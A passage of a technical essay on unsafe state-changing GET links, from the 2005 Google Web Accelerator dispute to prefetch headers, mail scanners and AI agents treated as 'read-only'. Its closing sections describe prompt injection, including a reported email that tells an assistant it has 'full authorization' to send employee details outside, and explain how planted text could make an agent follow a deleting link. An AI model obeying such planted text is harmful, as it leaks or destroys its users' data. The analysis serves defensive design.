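3. Therefore, a client that follows a link isn't answerable for what the site does in response.

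On the WHATWG mailing list, Sivonen (2005) called links that delete data "objectively wrong" under RFC 2616, the HTTP standard then in force, and wrote that Google was "free to follow those links without being responsible for the side effects". When another developer called Google's accelerator broken, Sivonen replied that the applications were broken instead. Tom Moertel, a programmer commenting on Heinemeier Hansson's first post, called the safety of GET a "contract" on which people were building new web technologies.

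Critics disputed both premises, and some also doubted that the conclusion followed from them.

### The force of "SHOULD NOT"

RFC 2616 said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" be used for actions other than retrieval. Willison looked up "SHOULD NOT" in RFC 2119, which defines such terms for IETF standards. It lets programmers go against a "SHOULD NOT" for valid reasons in particular circumstances, provided they understand the full implications and weigh the case carefully. Willison considered putting delete links behind a login "a perfectly acceptable compromise". If that was right, 37signals had used an exception the standard allowed, and clients had no guarantee that a GET would change nothing.

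Robert Sayre replied under Jason Fried's post that "Disobeying SHOULD-level requirements makes things break." An anonymous commenter on Ian Bicking's weblog similarly argued that ignoring a "SHOULD" is legal but will probably stop programs from working together. This is a good reply. The site knows it has made an exception and the client has no way to find out, so it seems fairer for the site to carry the risk.

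The sites also struggled to show that they had weighed the implications. In an update, Willison dropped the login argument because of forged requests. Such requests had been known since at least 2001, according to *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* (Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, 2021). Willison still thought the wording covered programmers who had thought long and hard about a dangerous GET, but he added that anyone who had overlooked forged requests and prefetching hadn't thought hard enough.

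According to a further update, POST alone doesn't stop forged requests either, since a hostile page can submit a form. Because of forged requests, requiring a login didn't make a delete link safe, but the reason to prefer POST in 2005 was that crawlers and prefetchers follow links and don't submit forms.

In 2014, the IETF introduced the "MUST" for site owners, which left them little room for exceptions. Sivonen's description "objectively wrong" overstated what RFC 2616 required, but it fits the current standard.

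### Relying on a standard that sites ignore

Bicking agreed that GET shouldn't have side effects but didn't think this settled who was responsible. Bicking's *Breaking the Web We Have* argued that a new program is at fault if it breaks things that worked before, regardless of who followed the specification. In October, Bicking compared people who cited the standard to defend the accelerator to an adult who pretends not to understand a child who says "ain't". In *A thought*, a reply to Sivonen, Bicking (2005) added that most web developers used links with side effects, and that telling them they were wrong achieved little.

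In the comments on Fried's post, Ryan Tomayko compared unsafe links to sites built only for Internet Explorer, because both limit which programs can use a site. But he thought Google should recognise common misuses of GET in "a quirks mode for HTTP", named after the mode in which browsers display old pages the way old browsers did. Heinemeier Hansson replied that browsers have to cope with the web as it is. He wrote that Apple's Safari would have failed if it had followed only the standards.

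A client's developer can reasonably rely on a standard unless they have reason to expect that sites depart from it. Google had such a reason, or it wouldn't have needed its question-mark rule. Its own Blogger service deleted comments through a link and, according to another commenter on Fried's post, its advertising service AdWords deleted campaigns the same way. After the reports of lost data in May, Google also knew that its precaution might not be enough.

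Bicking's argument has a drawback, however. If common practice always overrides the standard, a site gains nothing by following the standard, because clients have to treat its links as cautiously as any other site's.

### Whom the standard excuses

Even if GET is safe and clients may rely on that, this doesn't clearly excuse the company that makes the client. Bicking pointed out in *GWA and RFC 2616* that the standard cleared "the user" of responsibility for side effects but didn't specify whether the site or Google was responsible. Bicking called Google Web Accelerator a loophole in the specification because it searched for content like a crawler but presented itself as a user.

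The same passage urged programmers to make users aware of actions with unexpected significance, which the accelerator didn't do. Tomayko briefly read this as making the client responsible, then withdrew the comment and concluded that the passage was addressed to sites.

The 2014 revision closes this gap in the text by excusing "the client". In a 2017 discussion in the HTTP working group, Rose read the newer wording as leaving the judgement of safety to the client alone, presumably because a client can't know what the server is doing. The standard still only determines what a client requests by sending a message. A network protocol can't settle whether a company should keep distributing a program after learning that it deletes people's data.

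### HTML's share of the blame

Heinemeier Hansson first compared Google's accelerator to a faulty car that its maker should recall. A day later, in *Google: Recall, Developers: Improve*, he conceded that POST was the better way to change data. He still wanted Google to withdraw the product, because sites wouldn't all change overnight. He put much of the blame on HTML for making POST awkward to use. He compared this to designers misusing tables to lay out pages, which they mostly stopped doing when stylesheets offered something better. A commenter called Mark thought the comparison was weak, because an unsafe GET can destroy information, while a misused table only displays it badly.

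The difficulty with HTML was real. A page can't contain one form inside another. If the notes site had a page for editing several notes in a single form, the programmer couldn't put a separate delete form beside each note, although a delete link would fit anywhere. Bicking's readers suggested ways around this:

- **A second submit button.** The editing form could have an extra button for each note, named after the note to delete. Bicking thought this was often hard to add to an older application.
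- **A confirmation page.** The link could lead to a page with a POST button. Bicking objected that some deletions are minor or easy to undo, and that HTTP shouldn't dictate how many steps they take.

Moertel replied to Heinemeier Hansson that the problem was rarer than people claimed. In the lists that Rails generated, each "Destroy" link had its own table cell, and a one-button form would fit there. Moertel suspected that programmers mostly wanted to keep the sleek look of links, and argued that a dangerous control shouldn't look so inviting. Sivonen similarly opposed a proposal to let ordinary links send POST requests, because users then couldn't tell which links were safe.

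HTML has since removed the obstacle. A button can now submit a form elsewhere on the page, a feature that a commenter on Bicking's October post already knew from a draft:

```
<form id="delete17" method="POST" action="/delete">
  <input type="hidden" name="note" value="17">
</form>

<button form="delete17">Delete</button>
```

The button can be inside the editing form and still send only the delete request, so the limits of HTML no longer justify a programmer's use of a delete link.

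### Breaking the rule, preventing the harm and bearing the loss

Much of the dispute came from confusing who broke the rule with who could most easily have prevented the damage and who suffered it. A site can be at fault for breaking the rule even if someone else could have prevented the damage more easily, and the person who loses data may have had no part in either. Ascher (2005), in *google web accelerator vs rails*, was one of the few to separate these questions. Ascher wanted Google to stand by the standard but also make the program less destructive for its users' sake, and wanted the Rails developers to adapt.

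The sites broke the rule against using GET requests to change data. Fried acknowledged to Hicks that deletions should technically use buttons instead of links. Commenters argued over whether 37signals had "bent" or "broken" the rule, but nobody could show that the accelerator had violated it by sending a GET.

In May 2005, Google could probably have prevented the harm most easily. It controlled one program, its Web Accelerator, which could update itself, while the dangerous links were spread over many sites, some of which nobody maintained. A commenter on Heinemeier Hansson's first post listed possible precautions. The accelerator could have stopped prefetching on a site once the user had sent a POST, as people do when they log in. It could have skipped requests that would carry a cookie, or links with `onclick` code, such as an "Are you sure?" box. With each precaution, users would have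 lost only some speed.

A site that knew about the problem could also fix it with little work. 37signals quickly blocked Google's accelerator, and Backpack switched to POST the next day. The switch also protected Backpack's users from later prefetchers, whereas a change by Google would have covered only its own accelerator.

The loss fell mostly on users, who had written neither the site nor the accelerator. They had chosen to install the accelerator, but few could have known that a faster browser might delete their notes. Jarkko Laine, another commenter, compared Google's position to leaving the safety equipment out of a car because there would be no accidents if everyone obeyed the traffic rules. Laine called the metaphor bad, but it shows how both sides could be right, since a driver who runs a red light is at fault for the crash even though the manufacturer should have fitted seat belts.

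### Rails after the dispute

Tauber (2005), in *an http lesson from google*, hoped that a new generation of developers would learn from the accelerator the danger of using GET in place of POST. The Rails developers responded within days. Moertel wrote `button_to`, a function that takes the same parameters as Rails' usual link function but produces a small form with one button. intertwingly's *Taking the unsafe GETs out of Rails* (2005) publicised it on 8 May, along with a stylesheet that makes the buttons look like links.

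Heinemeier Hansson had promised something different, a link that used JavaScript to send a POST. For the notes site, a shortened version of the code would look like this:

```
<a href="/delete?note=17"
   onclick="sendAsPost(this.href); return false;">Delete</a>
```

Here `sendAsPost` stands for a few lines of JavaScript that build an invisible form and submit it to the link's address by POST. But the address is still in the `href`, so a program that doesn't run the script still sends a GET. Jodi, a Rails user, reported this on the project's mailing list about a link for voting on reviews. Crawlers sent a GET to the voting address, and so did people who opened the link in a new window. Jodi's server answered a GET by listing the votes, which kept crawlers from voting but also stopped people who used a new window. If a server accepts both methods for the change, the JavaScript doesn't protect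 against prefetchers.

Rails 1.1 addressed the problem on the server side in 2006. According to Ladd (2006), in *Rails is Web Architecture Friendly*, the starter code it generated for new applications accepted only POST for creating, updating and deleting records, and sent any other request for those actions back to the list. The code included the comment "GETs should be safe" and the address of the W3C's finding. This was arguably the easiest way to prevent the problem, because one change to the framework protected new applications even if their programmers had never heard of the dispute, though it didn't help existing applications.

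Later arguments were about whether frameworks or the programmers who use them were to blame. In *POST-only logic in protect_from_forgery considered harmful?*, a thread on the Rails forum, one participant worried that the framework's defence against forged requests checked only POST. An action that also answered GET would be exposed, and its programmer might assume that the framework protected it. Another participant thought this was the programmer's responsibility, since a one-line check of the request method would be enough.

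*When POST Becomes GET* (Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo, 2026) compares the defaults of current frameworks. In Rails, Laravel and Flask, an action accepts both GET and POST only if the programmer enables this, whereas a plain PHP script accepts both unless the programmer adds a check. In 2015, Brocklehurst was still advising Rails programmers to use `button_to` instead of a link that sends a delete request.

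Security specialists now tend to record a state-changing GET request as a flaw in the application. In January 2026, for example, the vulnerability database GCVE listed a flaw in an SAP accounting application that let an attacker make changes with "an inappropriate request type".

### How common state-changing GETs are

Bicking's case for caution depends on how many sites break the rule that GET requests should not change state. The 2005 estimates were impressions. Bicking thought most web developers used state-changing links, and *Google Web Accelerator and PHP* (Shiflett, 2005) called the rule "frequently violated". Researchers have since collected counts, but each group counted something different.

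Compagna and colleagues used two collections of requests, from 2017 and 2019, in which researchers had marked by hand the ones that changed something for a logged-in user. Khodayari and Pellegrino (2022), in *The State of the SameSite*, searched the 1,000 most popular sites for forms containing an anti-forgery token, assuming that such forms change something. Golinelli and colleagues recorded POST requests on the 10,000 most popular sites, resent each one as a GET request with the data in the URL, and checked whether the site gave an equivalent response.

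| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compagna and colleagues | State-changing requests that used GET | 126 of 991 (13%) |
| Khodayari and Pellegrino | Forms with an anti-forgery token that used GET | 721 of 6,951 (10%) |
| Golinelli and colleagues | Sites that accepted a GET in place of at least one POST | 407 of 10,000 (4%) |

The figures from Compagna and colleagues are the most useful for judging prefetchers, because they include ordinary links. Around 30% of the GETs in the 2017 collection were sign-outs, which do little damage. Khodayari and Pellegrino's count excludes links, and a prefetcher wouldn't submit the forms it includes. But some of those forms control important actions. Khodayari and Pellegrino found GET requests that an attacker could forge to delete a user's sketches on the art site Pixiv, or articles and videos on another site.

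Golinelli and colleagues measured how strictly sites separate GET from POST. They didn't log in or check whether the GETs changed anything. Nearly a third of the affected requests were for searching or filtering, where accepting both methods is usually harmless. A link-following program would rarely come across the GET addresses, since the sites' own pages send the data by POST, but an attacker could construct them. In seven cases, on two sites, the server rejected a POST with an invalid anti-forgery token but accepted the equivalent GET.

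The 2017 collection allows a rough estimate of the chance that following a link will change something, which none of these percentages measures. Of its 6,204 requests from 51 sites, 121 were state-changing GETs, or about 2%. At that rate, a program that followed 100 links in a logged-in session would trigger about two changes. The true rate could be quite different, because people recorded these requests while using the sites by hand, and the data is nine years old. Without comparable figures from 2005, nobody can say how much practice has improved, but the problem was clearly still common enough in 2017 to be worth accounting for when designing a client.

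### When the client has to open the link

A prefetcher can skip a doubtful link, and the user only waits a little longer. A mail scanner can't do the same, because suspicious links are the ones it most needs to check. If scanners skipped every link labelled "Confirm", attackers would put that label on links to their phishing pages.

This makes the case against the site stronger than it was in 2005. A site that uses up a login token in response to a GET has broken the rule, and it can also prevent the harm most easily, with a confirmation page or a typed code. Bicking's defence of existing practice doesn't help it much, because that defence relied on logins to keep robots out, and a site that emails a single-use link has put the login into the address. Its owner should expect some recipients' mail systems to open the link. In 2004, the W3C had already blamed the server for subscriptions that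 a mail program confirmed by prefetching.

The scanner's maker loses this defence if the scanner presses the button on a confirmation page. The scanner then sends a POST, which the standard doesn't class as safe, and the site has followed the standard. Responsibility is harder to assign when a page submits itself by JavaScript, because the scanner sends the POST but the site's script triggers it. The site could have avoided the problem by leaving the script out.

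The person harmed again has little control. An employee who can't log in usually chose neither the company's scanner nor the site's design.

### When the client can read the word "delete"

Rose excused the client on the grounds that it can't determine what the server will do. That is true of a program that has only the address `/n/17/x`, but less true of one that also interprets the link text, "Delete note 17".

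Software doesn't need much intelligence to check labels for signs of a destructive action. The crawler that Golinelli and colleagues built avoided buttons whose text suggested such an action, and discarded recorded POST requests whose addresses contained similar words, including words for signing out. The researchers describe this as an ethical safeguard. They couldn't rely on GET being safe because their crawler pressed buttons, but Google could have applied the same kind of check to links in 2005.

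A program that uses a list of words to decide which links to skip can still follow a delete link that shows only a picture of a bin, or one in a language the list doesn't cover. It can also skip a harmless help page called "How to delete a note". A program built on a language model can handle more of these cases, which also makes it harder for its maker to claim ignorance of what a link would do.

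Under the standard, the request is still safe even if the program understood the label, because safety is a property of the method. The site has still broken the rule by making a change in response. But the standard excuses the client for changes that it "does not request, and does not expect", and a program that has read "Delete note 17" has good reason to expect a deletion. If it opens the link without an instruction from its user to delete the note, its maker shares the blame with the site. If a link labelled "View note" deletes the note, the program had no warning, so the blame falls on the site or whoever wrote the misleading link.

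## Telling an automatic request from a person's click

If a server could tell that a person had chosen to open a link, it could delete note 17 for that person and refuse the same request from a prefetcher. The address, method and cookie can be the same in both cases, so the server needs an intent signal, a machine-readable mark on the request. The mark can show either that the request is automatic or that a user asked for the action, and the choice between the two matters most when a request has no mark.

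| | Marking the automatic request | Marking the deliberate request |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The header `Sec-Purpose: prefetch` | A POST from a button |
| How the server treats an unmarked request | As a person's click | As a program's visit |
| Result if a client leaves the mark out | The server may make a change nobody asked for | The server changes nothing, and a person may have to try again |

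### Headers that mark a prefetch

Mozilla's browsers sent the header `X-moz: prefetch` with their prefetches, and so did the first version of Google Web Accelerator. Jason Fried's post advised sites to answer such requests with status code 403, which means that the server refuses. The following rule for the Apache web server is modelled on Liip's *prevent prefetching from googles web accelerator*, with a line added for the header that browsers use today:

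```
RewriteEngine On
RewriteCond %{HTTP:X-Moz} prefetch [OR]
RewriteCond %{HTTP:Sec-Purpose} prefetch
RewriteRule ^/?delete - [F]
```

If either header contains the word "prefetch", the last line blocks any request whose path begins with `/delete`. Liip noted that the accelerator would request the page again when the user clicked, so the user loses only the time the prefetch would have saved.

If the header is missing, the rule does nothing and the server runs the delete code. The October 2005 version of the accelerator left the header out. Andrews raised this problem with Jason Bainbridge and added that Google's help page seemed out of date. In November, *Preventing Google Web Accelerator from prefetching* (Hindle, 2005) offered similar blocking code for Django, a Python web framework. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a Django developer, found nothing wrong with the code but thought that programmers should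 fix their applications instead. Google was still recommending the 403 response in July 2008. A poster in a forum thread (Samizdata and Umbra, 2008) quoted the advice without claiming that it worked.

Browser developers disagreed about whether to mark prefetches. Peters (2010), in *Output X-Purpose header for prefetch requests*, proposed a header to do this in WebKit, the browser engine that Safari and Chrome then shared. Peters reported that IMDB and Wikipedia already refused requests with Mozilla's header, and thought other site owners would want the same choice. One reviewer, Eric Seidel, objected that "a request is a request" and that browsers don't tell servers how they will display a page. Another, Alexey Proskuryakov, pointed out that a site that left prefetches out of its statistics would miss real visits, because the browser doesn't request a prefetched page again when the user opens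 it.

WebKit accepted the change, but it covered only links that a site had marked for prefetching. In 2014, Souders typed "www.s" into Chrome's address bar without pressing Enter and recorded 86 requests as Chrome loaded Shopify's home page in the background (*Unexpected prerender in Chrome*). Souders told a reader that Chrome sent no header to identify these requests.

The current header for identifying a prefetch is `Sec-Purpose`. Draft text for the Fetch standard, reviewed by van Kesteren, lists refusing a prefetch as one of the header's uses. A prerender has its own value, `prefetch;prerender`, according to http.dev's *Sec-Purpose*. Firefox switched from `X-Moz` to `Sec-Purpose` in version 115, according to canadahonk's *Replace X-Moz*. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) describes a plan to drop the older `Purpose` header in Chrome 139.

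Each renaming can disable a rule that checks only the old name. In the Chromium discussion, Google's Domenic Denicola called `Purpose` unreliable because only Chromium sent it, and only for some kinds of preloading, and expected no real breakage beyond perhaps some extra server load. That is probably right for sites that refuse prefetches to reduce load. But if the notes site relied on `Purpose` to protect its delete links, its users could start losing notes after a browser update.

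### robots.txt and nofollow

A site can also put instructions for automatic clients in robots.txt or on the links themselves, but it relies on the clients to obey them. The link value `rel="nofollow"` began in 2005 as a signal to search engines not to count a link in its target's favour, in order to discourage comment spam. Despite the name, it never guaranteed that programs wouldn't open the link.

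It was unclear whether conventions such as robots.txt and nofollow applied to prefetchers. One commenter on Jason Fried's post about Google Web Accelerator thought it should respect robots.txt. Another had found no mention of nofollow in Google's or Mozilla's documentation. A third, whose delete links had not been triggered in a test, wondered whether a tag asking search engines not to index the page had protected them. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents. Google says that its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when they act on a user's request, because the file is meant for crawlers that choose their own links.

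A mail scanner can't afford to obey robots.txt at all, because a phishing site could then keep every scanner out with two lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

### Why mail scanners hide

A mail scanner that identified itself would be easy to fool. A phishing site could show the scanner a harmless page and save the fake login form for the victim. This is called cloaking, and it is already common. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,933 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up phishing sites, in which 96.52% of the kits contained some form of cloaking. It also cites a study of 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019, in which the share that cloaked with code running in the visitor's browser rose from 23.32% to 33.70%. The second study's figures are lower at least partly because they leave out checks that run on the phisher's server, such as a check of the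 visitor's network address.

*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) describes how phishing pages try to detect scanners. A page may treat a visitor as a scanner if the mouse doesn't move or if the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, looks unusual. Some pages show their harmful content only after a real click or key press. The paper's detection tool can simulate clicks and delays to get past simple checks of this kind. These checks give scanner makers a strong reason to imitate people, and better imitation makes it harder for an honest login site to recognise a scanner.

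### What a wrong guess costs

Login providers try to recognise email scanners. Descope's *Checking for Email Scanners* describes a test that runs when a login link opens. A suspected scanner gets a page with a button, and everyone else goes straight to the login. Stytch, another provider, judges each visit from signals about the device. If it decides the visitor is a scanner, it doesn't count the visit as a login attempt, so the link's token stays unused.

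If either provider mistakes a scanner for a person, the scanner uses up the token and locks the user out, as it would have without the test. A person mistaken for a scanner only has to press a button at Descope, but at Stytch they would click a valid link and not get in. Since pressing a button takes so little effort, a site could show one to everyone instead of guessing, as a confirmation page does.

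The clues are also weak:

- **Network address.** A click from Microsoft's network is suspicious, but KnowBe4's *Identify and Address False Positives* warns that a scanner's address may look like an ordinary internet provider's. A security product may also pass the link to an outside service that opens it from somewhere else, sometimes hours later.
- **Timing.** Omeda, which sells email software to media companies, argues against treating every click within five seconds of sending as automatic. Some people do tap a link within three seconds, and some scanners come back a week or a month after delivery.
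- **Hidden links.** A sender can include a link that no reader can see. SoSafe, which runs phishing tests, does this and discounts all clicks on the same email from any address that opened the hidden link.

Hidden links work well for statistics, because the sender can correct the count afterwards. They help less with a login link, because a scanner may open the real link before the hidden one, and the server has to decide at once whether to accept the token.

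### How many email clicks are automatic

Independent researchers have mostly treated automatic clicks as errors to remove from their data. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied ten simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of a US hospital system in 2023. In two of the early months, a wrong setting let Microsoft's software open some of the test links, so the researchers discarded every click from a Microsoft network. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), another phishing study, filtered by behaviour instead, excluding 27 people with more than 20 recorded opens and clicks, and 22 who had clicked from several mail programs. These studies confirm that automatic clicks appear in real data, but they didn't set out to measure how common they are.

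The percentages come from companies that sell email services or ways to filter out automatic clicks:

| Source | What it counted | Period | Automatic clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlueLetter's *Bot clicks in 2026* (2026) | 105 million clicks on links in newsletters | January–May 2026 | 56% |
| Omeda | Clicks on 1.77 billion emails from its customers | January–March 2026 | 87.3% |
| Omnivery (2026) | Clicks on marketing emails to consumers | 2026 | About 16%, up from 2% in 2023 |
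| SoSafe | Clicks in phishing tests on its platform | Published by March 2026 | About 8% |

Each company used its own detection method, and nobody has checked the results against clicks of known origin. Their figures differ partly because their recipients differ. GlueLetter classed 84.8% of clicks from .gov addresses as automatic but only 7.0% of those from Gmail. But the companies also disagree about Gmail itself. Omnivery found that the automatic share of Gmail clicks jumped from around 6% to around 22% in late February 2026 and stayed there for more than 20 weeks, which covers most of GlueLetter's study period. Unless the two samples of Gmail users are very different, at least one of the methods must be misclassifying many clicks.

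The share of clicks that are automatic also overstates the share of mailboxes that have scanners. Suppose a newsletter with 20 links goes to 100 people. Scanners open every link in 10 of the mailboxes, and 20 readers click one link each. The sender records 200 automatic clicks and 20 human ones, so 91% of the clicks are automatic even though only 10% of the mailboxes have a scanner.

The false clicks still affect decisions. Marketing software often sends different messages to people who click and people who don't, so it can class someone as an interested customer because a scanner clicked, even if that person has read nothing. Media Operator's *Bots Account for the Majority of Clicks in Email* describes newsletter publishers reporting more clicks on an advertisement than the advertiser received.

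In a phishing test, a false click counts against an employee. ItsUnknown (2024), in *MDO Attack Simulation and false "positives*, wrote that more and more employees were denying clicks that the company's tests had recorded. If 8% of clicks are false, which is SoSafe's average, a reported click rate of 15% would fall to about 13.8% after correction, assuming each click came from a different employee. The correction changes little for the company, but some of the employees it sends for training will have done nothing wrong. False clicks could matter more for research, because Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and uneven scanning between groups could easily hide or imitate a difference that small.

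### AI agents that identify themselves

Some AI agents announce themselves. Google's agents use the label Google-Agent in the User-Agent header, but any program can copy that text. A signature is harder to fake. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A signed request has extra headers like these (shortened):

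```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796083200;keyid="k1";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:pX4v...:
```

The server gets the operator's public key from the address in the first line and uses it to check the signature. The second header lists what the signature covers, here the host the agent is contacting and the operator's address. The method builds on RFC 9421, the IETF's 2024 standard for signing HTTP messages. Cloudflare promoted the method for bots in 2025, and the IETF formed a working group that year. The group's specifications were still drafts in early 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, signed its requests.

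A valid signature shows the notes site which company's agent sent a request, but not whether the user wanted note 17 deleted. An unsigned request could come from a person, a scanner or an agent that doesn't sign. Agents such as Claude in Chrome work inside the user's own browser, so their page requests look like the user's.

Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves, similar to scanners'. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains how sites recognise visitors by their browser's traits and serve them different content, and considers a hostile version of the web that only AI agents would see. An agent that announces itself makes such targeting easier. Signing lets sites admit agents they trust, so it is better suited to access control than to protecting delete links.

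### Marking the deliberate request

Browsers already send a mark for some deliberate requests. When a click or key press leads to a new page, the browser adds this header:

```
Sec-Fetch-User: ?1
```

The value `?1` means "true". W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), still a working draft, specifies that the browser leaves the header out in all other cases and that scripts on a page can't set it. All the main browsers have supported the header since March 2023, according to MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User*. If the notes site had to keep its delete links, it could refuse any deletion request without this header, including one from a prefetcher that omitted every mark.

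The header shows that the user did something, but not that they chose this link. In browser test code on Searchfox, a script opens a link after an automation tool supplies the "user activation" that a real click would give. A hostile page could similarly wait for any click and then send the tab to `/delete?note=17`. The notes site would therefore also have to check `Sec-Fetch-Site`, which shows whether the request came from one of its own pages.

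Using a button that sends a POST request is simpler than checking prefetch headers, and it works in every browser. Blocking labelled prefetches stopped working when Google's accelerator dropped its label, but delete forms were unaffected because the accelerator sent only GET requests. The forms have needed no changes since, even though browsers have used `X-Moz`, `X-Purpose`, `Purpose` and `Sec-Purpose` to label prefetches.

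Marking deliberate requests works better than marking automatic ones, mainly because it requires cooperation only from clients that are meant to trigger the action, rather than from every client, including badly written ones and those whose operators have good reasons to hide them. A person's browser sends a POST because the button wouldn't work otherwise. The same reasoning supports using POST for one-click unsubscribing.

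Neither a POST request nor a `Sec-Fetch-User` header proves that a person clicked, because software can press buttons too. A scanner that simulates a click on a confirmation page sends the same POST as a person. An agent in the user's browser can also press "Delete", and if it controls the browser through an automation tool, its clicks may carry `Sec-Fetch-User`.

Even so, a site loses nothing by requiring the POST. A scanner that imitates people well enough to press buttons wouldn't label its requests as automatic, so a rule that blocks labeled requests would miss it too. Requiring the POST still prevents programs that only open links from triggering the change. A POST from an AI agent also shows that the agent chose an action rather than just opening a page, though it may have misunderstood its user or followed instructions planted on the page.

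## Is an AI agent that only follows links read-only?

Since a well-built site makes changes only in response to methods such as POST, it is tempting to limit an AI agent to opening links and treat it as harmless. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent sends only GET requests.
2. GET is a safe method.
3. Safe requests change nothing on the server.
4. Therefore, the agent changes nothing.

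Some products rely on this argument. Docker makes a toolkit for building agents, and its *Fetch Tool* page describes the part that fetches web pages as "read-only" because it supports only GET. PolicyLayer sells software that controls what agents may do. Its *fetch* page rates a similar tool as low risk on the grounds that GET requests "are idempotent and cannot modify server state". Its *playwright_get* page gives another tool the same rating, but more carefully states that GET has no side effects "by HTTP convention".

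Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a setting that blocks all HTTP methods except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends it "for enhanced security". Vaughan (2026) goes further in *Securing Codex CLI*, calling the permitted methods "read-only" and writing that the setting stops the agent from submitting forms.

*Agents ask too many questions*, by the developer Virgil|文剛, argues that agents interrupt their users too often to ask for permission, but that an agent that decides for itself which actions are harmless can be tricked. It therefore proposes separate software, a "policy layer", that inspects each action and allows it without asking the user if it is "objectively read-only". Its examples of read-only actions are an HTTP GET, reading a file and listing a directory.

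### The third premise

The third premise is mistaken because it equates what the client requests with what the server does, and the safe request that deletes note 17 is a counterexample. The method is objective, as Virgil wants, but it describes the message rather than its effect. The operating system itself carries out a file read, whereas the effect of a GET depends on somebody else's code.

This also undermines Virgil's answer to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or message to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. Virgil argues that if a page told the agent to delete all the user's data, the policy layer would classify the deletion as a write and block it. That is true if the site deletes by POST, but if it deletes by link, the request is a GET and the policy layer approves it without asking for confirmation. Virgil discusses GET requests that leak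 secrets, but not ones that change something.

PolicyLayer's reason has a second flaw, because deleting note 17 is idempotent too.

What Docker's tool can change can depend on its configuration. The tool can't send a request body, but whoever sets it up can attach fixed headers, typically credentials, to every request. Docker's example is an access token for a company's internal documentation. If the notes site accepted such a token in place of a session cookie, the "read-only" tool could delete note 17. Docker advises restricting the tool to the sites that should receive the token. This keeps the token from leaking to other sites, but the tool can still follow unsafe links on the permitted ones.

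### A better version of the argument

The argument is stronger without the third premise, claiming only that most links are harmless and that the rest are the site's fault. Both claims are largely true. Limiting an agent to GET requests also prevents many unwanted changes, since the agent can't place an order, post a comment or delete a note on any site that follows the HTTP standard. A programming agent that downloads documentation from a short list of sites will rarely come across a delete link.

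*Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks for testing agents on the live internet, limits its tasks to "read-only or low-impact interactions" such as browsing, searching and comparing information. "Low-impact" is a more defensible description than "read-only" alone.

An agent that opens many links may change something even if most links are safe. In the collection of requests from 2017 discussed earlier, about 2% were state-changing GETs. If each link an agent opens has a chance *p* of changing something, and the links are independent, the chance that *n* links cause at least one change is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, this is 18% for 10 links and 64% for 50. Real links aren't independent, because a site that deletes by GET in one place probably does so in others, and an agent that chooses its links well would have a lower *p*. The calculation also assumes that the agent is logged in.

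Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended wants to know what might happen to their data. The claim about fault doesn't address that, and blaming the site for breaching a standard won't bring back note 17. The better argument therefore supports letting an agent open ordinary public pages without asking, but not calling it read-only, especially if it has access to the user's logins or mail.

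### Agents compared with prefetchers and scanners

Google Web Accelerator had the user's cookies and mail scanners have the user's messages. An agent may have both.

| | Google Web Accelerator | Mail scanner | Agent with only a fetch tool | Agent in the user's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the user's logins? | Yes | No | Only if someone adds credentials | Yes |
| Sees links in the user's mail? | Only in webmail the user has open | Yes | If the user connects a mailbox | If the user is signed in to webmail |
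| Runs a page's scripts? | No | Some do | Usually not | Yes |
| Presses buttons? | No | A few may | No | Yes |
| Can text on a page persuade it to open a link? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it use a link's label to decide? | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

Whether following a link on a web page changes anything depends mostly on whether the agent is logged in. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that the same web action can have different consequences depending on authentication and session history. This is why an agent in the owner's browser could delete note 17, but an agent without cookies could not.

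An agent that only follows links in a browser can still send POST requests, because the browser runs the scripts on each page it opens. The self-submitting pages that defeat some mail scanners would work the same way here. The agent is limited to GET only if something outside the browser blocks the other methods, as the Codex setting does.

Agents often retry failed requests. For example, jupyterlite-ai, an assistant for programming notebooks, has one tool that fetches pages from the AI provider's servers and another that fetches them from the user's browser. Its documentation says that if the first tool can't reach an address, the agent must retry it with the second when that tool is available. This is sensible for an article, but it can cause problems when the link changes something on the site. If the first request used up a login token before something went wrong, the second will fail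 because the token is no longer valid. A link that adds an item to a cart might add it twice.

An agent can harm a site without changing any of its data if it sends enough requests. PolicyLayer warns customers that an agent stuck in a retry loop can make thousands of calls a minute, even with read-only tools. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that OpenAI's agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites earlier that year (Greig, 2026).

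An agent can also cause other automatic clients to send requests. Willison was concerned that an agent might leak data by pasting a link into a chat service that fetches links for previews. Such a fetch could also use up a one-time login link that the agent had pasted, even if the agent never opened it.

#### Hostile text

The owner of a hostile page can persuade an AI agent to follow a link, because the agent reads the page's text and may act on it. With Google Web Accelerator, the owner could only supply the link. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a routine message about a company restructuring, but mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In tests on ChatGPT, the attack worked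 half the time when the user asked the assistant to research that day's emails and check every relevant source.

That email was meant to steal data, and OpenAI reports that most attacks of this type fail because the model refuses. But OpenAI lists following a link among the actions that become dangerous when an attacker can influence the agent. If opening a link changes something, an attacker only has to persuade the agent to look at a page, and that request is much easier to disguise than "delete this note".

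#### Reading the label

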